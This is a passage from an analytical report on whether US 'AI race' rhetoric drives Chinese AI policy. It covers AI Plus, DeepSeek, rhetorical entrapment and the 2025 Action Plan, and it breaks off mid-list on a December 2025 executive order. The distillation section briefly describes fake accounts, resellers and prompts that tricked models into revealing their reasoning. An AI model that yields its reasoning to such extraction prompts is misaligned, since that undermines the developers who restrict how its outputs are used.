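Official statements are less reliable evidence because governments make them for effect. On 14 September 2026 the state newspaper Global Times published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The article quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance. He was responding to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development.

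Beijing denounced a proposal to go slower, but Amodei had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their companies' lead over China. To Beijing, this amounted to an offer of restraint on condition that China stayed behind. The episode shows how easily a race narrative can turn a proposal for restraint into another grievance. It doesn't show that tone was the problem, because Guo could reasonably have objected to the condition however politely Amodei had phrased it.

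Xin Qiang, a specialist on America at Fudan University, told the newspaper that Americans worry China will catch up if they slow down or regulate more tightly, and that safety suffers as a result. This explanation is close to the spiral model because it attributes American policy to fear. But he also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages and hold other countries back, which sounds more like the deterrence model, where the rival is driven by ambition. The interview supports both readings, which would call for different Chinese policies.

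In the article, Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, says only that the United States won't be able to constrain Chinese progress, and nobody says that China will race because of what Americans say. State media would probably write this way whether or not China was racing, because a government with a secret AGI programme would have no reason to announce it in an English-language newspaper.

Two weeks later, the state magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), which explicitly argues that race narratives can become self-fulfilling, or "performative". It says that if each side assumes the other would exploit any restraint, speeding up looks rational to both. It describes something like a security dilemma, in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance and Chinese advances then strengthen the case for restrictions. The author is Edemilson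 Paraná, a Brazilian sociologist, so the article isn't evidence of what Chinese officials or scholars think. At most, it suggests that the magazine's editors found the argument useful.

Neither Xiao nor the Global Times article mentions the commission's proposal. Both are responding to years of American language about winning, including the proposal. Chinese observers clearly disliked that language and described it as dangerous, but they did not write that the call for a Manhattan Project was a turning point.

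### What China did

China's main AI policy since the proposal has been AI Plus, which aims to get AI into use throughout the economy. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner's essays and eight months before the commission's report. The State Council turned it into a detailed programme in August 2025, with targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices. In October 2025 the party leadership again called for AI Plus across the economy in its proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, and used its most urgent language for chips and other technologies that China still buys from abroad.

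One of the commission's own senior policy analysts has since described this strategy in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). According to the paper, China's theory is that AI leadership depends on widespread adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese companies publish their models openly and sell access cheaply so that more people build on them. Factories, robots and logistics networks that use the models produce data that developers can use to improve the next ones.

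Luong still sees this as a serious competition. He begins the paper by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades, and warns that chip controls do little to stop China from gaining an advantage through its factories. But this is a different contest from the one that Helberg, sixteen months earlier, had said China was in.

Luong notes that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is often translated as "artificial general intelligence". In Chinese policy documents, it usually means AI that can do many kinds of task, with goals such as higher factory output, and doesn't imply matching the human mind. An English reader who searches translated documents for "AGI" may therefore find a national goal that their authors did not intend.

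The spending figures also fit the view that China is not racing to build AGI. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. The same analysts expected American spending to pass $400 billion in 2026 and Chinese spending to stay flat. Bank of America's estimate for China in 2025 was higher, at up to $98 billion, but still far below the American total. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run on Luong's list for 2025.

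However, low spending doesn't prove that China has no desire to race to AGI. A country that can't get enough chips to race may decide to present slower development as the better strategy. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it out of necessity. If it was necessity, China might change course as soon as it has the chips.

Chinese companies have been more willing than the government to talk about very advanced AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. NBC News reported the next month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice. Wu's speech is weak evidence that the commission's proposal, made ten months earlier, provoked a Chinese response. Silicon Valley companies had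 been setting such goals for years, and a company that sells cloud computing has its own reasons to predict enormous demand for it.

Some government support could also serve an AGI effort. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. According to the USCC chapter, local governments had pooled scarce advanced chips in large state-run data centres by 2024. A national project could take over these centres, but at least 16 local governments were giving companies vouchers to use them. The vouchers spread access to the chips across many users, whereas a Manhattan Project would concentrate it.

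There is no sign in the public record that the proposal changed China's course. The main policy was already in place, and its emphasis on adoption grew afterwards. So the third link in the test, a change in the rival's behaviour, is missing. The obvious explanation is that Beijing gave the recommendation little weight because Congress hadn't acted on it. An American AGI programme with substantial funding and a DX rating might have had a very different effect.

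### Whether China could be provoked or is racing in secret

Two recent works argue that the race to superintelligence is so far mostly an American idea. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the classic 2018 paper on race narratives, returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

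China's State Council described AI as a field of international competition in 2017, but its plan didn't mention superintelligence or permanent dominance. Americans did the most to spread the narrative of a race for these. Transformer traces part of that narrative to Eric Schmidt's 2021 commission, which it describes as "stacked with industry insiders", and says the commission's report influenced both policy and the choice of officials. Rendall and colleagues write that some promoters of the narrative probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat.

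Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, which would increase the risk of war and of humanity losing control of AI.

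They give better evidence that China isn't racing than that race talk could provoke it. For the first claim, they rely on several observers of Chinese policy, although some of them wrote in early 2025, before the detailed AI Plus programme and before Alibaba announced its goal. For the second, they cite only Grace Werner's 2024 essay in Palladium. Werner reasons well about what a frightened Chinese government might do, but she gives no example of talk of superintelligence changing a Chinese decision.

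Werner's reasoning also allows for a different response from China. If China believed the story but thought it couldn't catch up, it might try to stop everyone from building AGI, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Provocation could therefore lead to sabotage or war even if China never joined the race, and someone who watched only China's AI spending would miss the warning signs.

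The Rendall paper also argues, following Ó hÉigeartaigh, that governments are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. This conflicts with the idea that China is easy to provoke, because a government that dismisses superintelligence shouldn't be very frightened by American plans to build it. The two arguments are consistent only if Beijing starts to take superintelligence seriously at some point. Aschenbrenner expected that it would, and thought progress in AI would bring this about regardless of what anyone said.

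The evidence so far concerns what China does in public, so it might not reveal a secret programme. China has run one before. The USCC chapter describes Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. The United States also hid the Manhattan Project from most Americans. The lack of a known Chinese AGI programme can therefore reassure Americans only to the extent that they would probably have noticed one.

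Suppose, in the worked model, that American analysts think there is a 40% chance that China has a secret AGI programme. They are then only 60% confident that China will restrain itself, which is below the two-thirds needed for America to hold back, so America races. Suppose they then search hard for the programme and find nothing.

| Chance that a real programme would stay hidden | Chance of a programme after finding nothing | Trust in Chinese restraint | America's better choice |
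|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 71% | Restrain |
| 75% | 33% | 67% | Either |
| 90% | 38% | 63% | Race |

The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how well China could hide a programme. It could easily hide a small research group or a plan for a later effort. According to the USCC chapter, national security uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the computing power that commercial uses do. An attempt to train the world's most capable model would be much harder to hide, because it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, whose absence from companies and universities would attract attention.

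China's chip shortage makes such an effort even harder to conceal. If the state had taken a large share of the country's best chips for a secret project, companies such as Z.AI and Moonshot would have had even fewer to train on. American export controls and limited domestic production already explain the shortage these companies face, without a secret project, and the companies have kept releasing models close to the frontier.

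A large Chinese programme to build superintelligence is therefore unlikely at present, though a smaller one is quite possible. This conclusion would be much weaker if China could make enough advanced chips at home, because a secret project could then grow without depriving others of chips. It would also be weaker if new methods let developers build very capable AI with far less computing power.

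## DeepSeek and the argument that China's conduct drives the competition

In January 2025, two months after the commission called for a race to AGI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that convinced many Americans that China was catching up. The loudest talk of a race followed the release. People who reject the self-fulfilling account think Chinese advances usually come before such talk. In their view, China has been building chip factories, copying American models and preparing for AI-enabled war for its own reasons, and American politicians describe a race because one already exists.

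### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, rated it as equal to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier built High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for all of DeepSeek's work. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview he gave in July 2024. He said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for the company but money never had been. The company's mission statement is about curiosity and doesn't mention competition or national stakes. Liang did have a patriotic ambition. He was tired of Chinese companies applying what others had invented and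 wanted them to contribute original work. But he spoke of the Western research community with admiration rather than fear.

Founders often give interviewers a flattering account of their motives, but Liang's can be checked against leaked minutes of a meeting he held with investors in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes in *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told the investors much the same thing, that advanced machine intelligence was the only problem worth working on.

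The evidence about DeepSeek's ties to the state was mixed. Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, suggested that such ties could explain the company's rapid rise, citing Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang. But that meeting took place on the day R1 came out, so it can't explain how DeepSeek built the model. Liang was one of nine people Li had asked to speak, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek?*, and the guests included bankers and a champion gymnast. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* reported that DeepSeek had attracted little attention in China until then.

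On the other hand, Fortune (2025) reported that High-Flyer had turned to AI under regulatory pressure, to fit in with the government's growing interest in it. DeepSeek may therefore have followed the state's priorities, but there was no good evidence in January 2025 that it was carrying out a state plan.

### How the release became a Sputnik moment

The American alarm came a week later. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot topped the app charts and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, repeated the phrase. In a short speech that day, *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) described the release as an "announcement from China".

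Schumer went further in a longer speech the next day, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first, and asked for the laws and investments America needed to win. President Trump was calmer. Steidler, in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, quotes him calling the news "positive" and a wake-up call for American industry, though he too wanted companies to concentrate on winning.

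These politicians were reacting to something real: a Chinese company had built a model, R1, that came close to the best American models despite more than two years of chip controls. Even if nobody in America had mentioned an AI race, R1 would still have existed and investors would still have sold their Nvidia shares.

The Soviet state launched Sputnik, however, whereas a privately funded company built R1 and gave it away. Schumer inferred a national contest for AGI from an efficient chatbot, although R1 provided almost no evidence of what the Chinese government wanted. Chinese advisers had already compared AlphaGo to Sputnik, and an American writer had used the same comparison to call for a response to China's 2017 plan.

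*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how people in both countries explained DeepSeek's chips. American officials saw evidence that chips were getting past the export controls, which they took as a reason for more controls. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, saw evidence that the controls had failed and that pressure only made Chinese companies more inventive. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

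Liu and Widder conclude that race claims justify spending and restrictions, which officials then cite as proof of the race. Their comparison shows that people could interpret R1 in more than one way, but not that Washington would have chosen different policies under another interpretation.

### What China planned before the talk

DeepSeek is only one company, and the wider case against the thesis relies on Chinese state policy. The analyst Brandon Kirk Williams (2025) makes a representative version of this case in *The Washington Quarterly*. He argues that Xi Jinping has a strategy to make China the world's leading power in science and technology, and that a competition lasting decades compels the United States to respond. The commissioner Jacob Helberg put the argument more bluntly when he said that China was racing towards AGI.

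The timing of China's chip policy supports the argument that China's conduct drives the competition. Chinese governments have tried to build a chip industry since the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). The current effort began in 2014, when the State Council published an outline for the industry and created an investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with $21 billion in state-backed finance. In 2015, the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in chips within a decade, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021). Tiffert (2023) puts the second round of the fund, in 2019, at about $32 billion.

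America's turn to open competition with China came later. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, dated it to the national security and defence strategies of 2017 and 2018.

| Years | Chinese steps | American steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 1980s** | The state's 863 Plan starts to support AI research | — |
| **2014** | Chip outline and first Big Fund | Third Offset military strategy |
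| **2015** | Made in China 2025 | Ban on sales of Xeon chips to military supercomputing centres |
| **2017** | National AI plan; Xi calls for faster military use of AI | National Security Strategy turns to great-power competition |
| **2018–2019** | Second Big Fund | National Defense Strategy; ban on sales to ZTE; sanctions on Huawei |
| **2020** | Military textbook makes AI-enabled war the main model | — |

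Chinese officials also explained their reasons at the time. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) finds that official texts from 2011 and 2012 treated chips mainly as a matter of economic competitiveness. In September 2013, Vice Premier Ma Kai tied them to "national information security". Edward Snowden had begun revealing American electronic surveillance three months earlier, which may partly explain the change. In July 2014 the party newspaper, People's Daily, warned that the chip industry might be facing its last window of opportunity. Chinese officials and the party press were worried about depending on foreign technology several years before American politicians began talking about an AI race.

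The state set its goal of self-reliance before the American sanctions, but the sanctions affected how Chinese companies responded to it. According to the German research institute MERICS, Chinese venture capitalists largely ignored chips until 2018 and 2019, when American sanctions on Huawei led more companies to join the drive for self-reliance. Li reported from Shenzhen in 2018 that the ban on sales to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, had exposed China's dependence on foreign chips.

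China's military planning is also older than the talk of a race. For example, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, responded to the Third Offset. A Hoover Institution paper describes what followed. In October 2017 Xi called for faster "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building its forces and methods of command around AI. By May 2018 a state defence company had flown a swarm of 200 drones. China's Military Museum displayed a model of such a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier.

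Some PLA writers looked well beyond drones to a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow, according to an article in Lawfare. These ideas later entered official teaching. The 2020 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook made AI-enabled war the dominant model of future conflict, according to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025).

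American plans may have prompted some of this work, but American officials were also reacting to what China and Russia could do. According to the Hoover paper, the Pentagon started the Third Offset because the two countries were becoming able to keep American forces out of their regions.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American models. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

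Much of the dispute is about how the companies got the answers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts that tricked models into revealing their reasoning. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the famous $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's model left out the cost of the data it had acquired this way. They were more careful about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

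China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if America acted against Chinese companies, but also offered talks (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

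The ministry was right that distillation is common. Hsiao (2026) also reports, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models. But the makers of those Chinese models publish them for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry's reply didn't address the fake accounts. Moonshot had separately denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

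Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one of several causes, along with advances in engineering and algorithms.

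This episode is good evidence that Chinese conduct drives American alarm, because no American speech made Chinese companies collect these answers. They had a commercial reason to do it, and American chip controls gave them another. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the answer to one expensive query.

But distillation is also an odd way to try to win a race, since it helps a company stay close behind the leader at low cost. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had themselves used about 5,000 answers from o1 to train a Chinese model, warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

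### Competition that needs no speeches

Some critics of the thesis argue that any two great powers would compete over a technology this useful, whether or not China is unusually ambitious. The political scientist John Mearsheimer is the best-known defender of the general theory, which holds that great powers seek as much power as they can because no one protects them and they can't be sure of each other's intentions.

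Economic growth gives governments another reason to compete. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch defended American competition against calls for a six-month pause, arguing in part that gaps in growth compound. An economy that grows 2% a year faster than its rival's gains nearly 50% on it in 20 years. Two governments could know each other's intentions perfectly and still want the stronger economy and army, because both would help them in disputes such as the one over Taiwan.

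Companies have their own reasons to compete, and their closest rivals are often in the same country. In May 2024 DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese companies that had nothing to do with the US government. It released a model that cost users about one-seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he hadn't expected this and had set his price a little above his costs.

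The structural argument explains why there is competition better than it explains the form the competition takes. American and Chinese leaders face similar structural pressures, yet some Americans wanted a crash programme for AGI while Beijing concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. The argument also can't establish how dangerous the competition has to be. In the worked model, two states that both want an advantage might still restrain themselves if racing is risky enough and they trust each other.

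### Ambition or fear

Documents that officials and officers write for their own side give some evidence of their motives. The Chinese chip documents of 2013 and 2014 express both fear of dependence and a wish to leap ahead. The military material is harder to read as purely defensive. PLA strategists described "intelligence dominance" as the key to victory in war, and General Liu Guozhi, who ran the armed forces' science and technology commission, called military AI a rare chance to leapfrog.

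Technical papers offer similar evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Some researchers used distillation to fit image-recognition models onto drones for navigation and targeting. A PLA cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5, by then an old model, to summarise military source code, then trained a private model on the summaries. These researchers were solving practical problems for their own armed forces and had no reason to exaggerate for American readers.

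Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *What Does China Want?*, a larger study of Chinese rhetoric. Drawing on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, they judged China to be a status quo power with limited aims, concerned mostly with its own stability. Several scholars disputed this in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). One objection, summarised by ChinaMed (2026), is that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses when it criticises America.

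American working documents are also more restrained than the speeches. The main justification for the 2022 chip rule was China's weapons programmes, and the agencies that exposed the distillation campaigns wouldn't say that Beijing had directed them. In both countries, documents for specialists describe real military and economic worries but offer much less support for the idea that either government is in an all-or-nothing race to AGI.

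The spiral model can also explain much of this evidence. A state that wants only security will build chip factories, train its army to use AI and copy the best foreign technology if it fears its rival. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* similarly argues that Beijing's search for stability makes other countries feel less safe.

The worked model shows how little such conduct reveals. Suppose American analysts think there is a 25% chance that China is expansionist. If all expansionist states and 90% of security seekers would create a chip fund, learning about the fund should raise the analysts' estimate only to 27%. Plans to attack a neighbour would be much more informative, because fewer security seekers would make them.

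This answer weakens the inference from China's conduct to Chinese ambition, but it doesn't show that American rhetoric caused the fear, so it helps less than critics of the race narrative sometimes suppose. Chinese leaders could be afraid of American military power, surveillance and sanctions without paying attention to speeches. The chip documents suggest that some of this fear existed by 2013.

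Whether a state acts from ambition or fear still matters for policy, because deterrence is the standard response to a greedy state but not to a frightened one, as the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) points out in *Fear Factor*.

### A bad response to a real threat

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) also offers a way to criticise an arms race without deciding who started it, by asking whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, the state should go ahead even though its rival may respond. If the build-up doesn't suit the threat, Glaser calls it suboptimal arming, and the resulting race leaves the state less safe than it could have been.

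The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is a clear example. American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed for a rapid build-up. The Soviet Union was a real adversary, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found that it had four such missiles and the United States had about forty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* recounts the episode and argues that the build-up hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

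If Chinese companies are collecting answers from American models through fake accounts, better checks on accounts would protect those models without making China less secure. A crash programme for AGI would be a poor response, because it would give Chinese companies better models to copy unless America also stopped the copying. The Bulletin makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal and so sped up its bomb.

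Defenders of a fast American programme can reply that a mismatch is much easier to see afterwards. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin nonetheless says the scientists were right to start, given what they knew. A government that believes AGI may be decisive is in a similar position and may not get reliable intelligence in time.

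That is a good reason to find out more about Chinese projects, but a weaker reason to race to AGI, since the available evidence suggests that China isn't doing so on a large scale. Race talk probably does some of its harm by making speed look like the answer to every Chinese action. For instance, cheaper Chinese models might have been a reason to study DeepSeek's methods, which the company had largely published, rather than to call for beating China to AGI.

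### Three claims about rhetoric

Critics of the race narrative often switch between claiming that it creates the race, that it has its effect through the policies it justifies, and that it intensifies a rivalry that would exist anyway.

The claim that rhetoric created the race is mostly wrong. China's chip programme and military AI research came before the rhetoric, and its companies had commercial reasons to compete. Liang seems to have wanted AGI for its own sake. A race for superintelligence might be an exception, because Americans have done the most to promote that idea. But if China does join such a race, American products may influence it more than American speeches do, as AlphaGo did in 2016.

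Rhetoric more plausibly works through policy. American policies clearly changed Chinese behaviour. Sanctions on Huawei brought private money into chips, and a shortage of computing power made distillation more attractive. The evidence that race talk produced those policies is weaker, because the officials responsible also had military reasons for them. Race talk may have made the controls broader or brought them forward, which would make it partly responsible for the consequences, though nobody has worked out to what extent.

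The claim that rhetoric intensifies an existing rivalry is the easiest to accept and the hardest to test, since almost any rise in tension seems to confirm it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. But this escalation consists of policies, and it might happen just as fast without the speeches. Showing that rhetoric contributed requires finding a decision that it hastened or enlarged. The best candidate so far is the Chinese regulators' move against Nvidia's H20 chip after Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction, though the regulators had other reasons to act.

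Hostile words also have less effect when little trust is left. In the worked model, a hostile speech starts a race only if the listener had been confident enough to hold back. If China's leaders had already decided by 2014 that they couldn't safely depend on American technology, later speeches about winning probably did little to change their minds about chips. Those speeches could have mattered more for AGI, since Beijing seems to be undecided about it.

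## How race talk bound American AI policy in 2025 and 2026, and where it did not

Talk of a race could also change American policy even if no one in Beijing paid attention to it. A president who has promised voters that America will win may find it awkward to slow down later, even if he comes to think he should. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. Speakers lose policy options because their own public justifications make those options hard to defend.

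If this happens in Washington, it would show that race talk shaped a policy, which is the first link in the test. It would also explain how a story that companies told to win contracts or avoid regulation could persist after they no longer had a reason to tell it.

### How governments get caught by their own words

Frank Schimmelfennig developed the idea in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's decision to admit the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe. Germany and Britain were in favour, but governments such as France's and Spain's expected to lose influence or subsidies, and they had enough bargaining power to limit the applicants to a looser association. But since the 1950s the member states had described their project as a community open to Europe's democracies, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of it. The reluctant governments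 could not object openly without looking like hypocrites, so they gave way, and in 1993 the EU promised the applicants eventual membership.

The trap works in four steps:

1. A government publicly justifies its conduct by some standard.
2. Someone points out that this standard requires a policy the government dislikes.
3. The government can't find a reply that its audience would accept.
4. It adopts the policy, although nobody has changed its mind.

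Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson's *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007) focuses on rhetorical coercion, in which a speaker leaves opponents without an acceptable reply. Its main example is the Druze, an Arab religious minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. The Druze argued that citizens who share the burden of defence deserve equal rights. Jewish politicians had long tied citizenship to military service themselves, so they had no respectable way to refuse.

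Krebs and Jackson separate the terms of an argument from the policy that supposedly follows from them. A politician who accepts the terms can still deny that the policy follows, so rhetorical coercion works only if the politician can neither reject the terms nor deny that the policy follows from them. This distinction matters for AI because most policymakers in Washington agree that America should win the race but disagree about what winning requires.

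James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) describes a different kind of pressure. In his model of a crisis, each leader can attack, back down or keep escalating in public. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and this penalty, called an audience cost, grows as the crisis goes on. Eventually neither leader is willing to back down. Fearon also saw a benefit, because a threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would hurt the leader who made it.

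In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) tested whether leaders lose public support when they make a threat and then back down. In a survey experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In both versions, no American troops went and the invader won. Yet 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, 16 points more than the 33% who disapproved of the one who stayed out. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

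Suppose that, in the worked model, a leader who has promised to win suffers a similar loss at home, of 0.5, for any restraint, whatever the rival does. Restraint is then worth 4p − 0.5 on average, while racing is still worth 2 + p, so the trust needed for restraint rises from 67% to 83%. If the loss is 1, restraint is never better than racing, even for a leader who is certain the rival will hold back.

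Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) comes closest to describing what critics fear about AI. It tries to explain why great powers so often expand until they provoke a coalition against themselves. Snyder argues that groups that stand to gain from expansion, such as armed services and certain industries, pool their influence and win everyone else's support with exaggerated claims about threats and easy victories. In what he calls blowback, leaders later come to believe their own propaganda, or the public and younger officials believe it and hold the leaders to it.

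Twenty years later, Snyder and Erica Borghard expressed scepticism about audience costs in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011). They argued that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI, because "we will win the AI race" is much vaguer than the threat in Tomz's survey. Nobody has said what would count as winning, so a president can describe almost any policy that way.

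### "Winning the Race"

The Trump administration promised to win the AI race in the title of its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025. The government's *AI Action Plan* website opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan, as quoted by Asia Times, compares this race with the space race and calls victory imperative. Spokane Public Radio (2025) quotes Trump as saying on the day of the plan's release that "America is going to win".

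Much of the plan fits its title. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), told agencies to find and remove regulations that slowed AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal AI money. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and resistance to Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI standards.

But the plan included safety measures despite its race language. It supported research on how AI systems work and how to control them, and it called for officials to test whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also proposed a new binding rule that institutions with federal research funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which officials would enforce rather than rely on voluntary promises. The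 plan justified some of this work in competitive terms, on the grounds that the military can't rely on AI whose behaviour nobody can predict.

The plan may have done more harm to people who wanted safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when it came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people arguing for guardrails in China. This is a single remark, and there is no evidence that Beijing dropped a safety rule because of the plan. Still, it suggests that American rhetoric could matter by weakening the Chinese officials and experts who favour restraint, even if it doesn't frighten China's leaders.

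Companies had made the same argument in Washington for years before the government adopted it as a slogan. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces this history and is the basis for much of the Transformer article. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. When the administration asked for advice on the action plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and gave beating China as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and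 looser copyright rules.

(Hashim is also Transformer's editor. The publication discloses that its main funder backed think tanks that, by its own account, helped to shape the Biden administration's China policy.)

This history looks like the first half of Snyder's account, in which interested groups spread an exaggerated story. It doesn't yet show the story constraining anyone.

### The attempt to override state laws

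In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. This was a good opportunity for race talk to force politicians to accept a policy they disliked, but senators had replies that their voters would readily accept, such as protecting children and defending states' right to make their own laws.

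Three weeks later, the action plan took a more careful approach. It proposed steering money away from states with "burdensome" rules but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump went further and asked for one federal standard that "supersedes all states". Republicans in Congress tried again that November to preempt state enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

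Congress had not passed a law on the matter when Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. The order doesn't name China, but in it he wrote that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

A president can't repeal state laws, so the order attacked them indirectly:

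- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- Agencies were to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws, except for those on child safety, most rules about data centres, and states' own use of AI.

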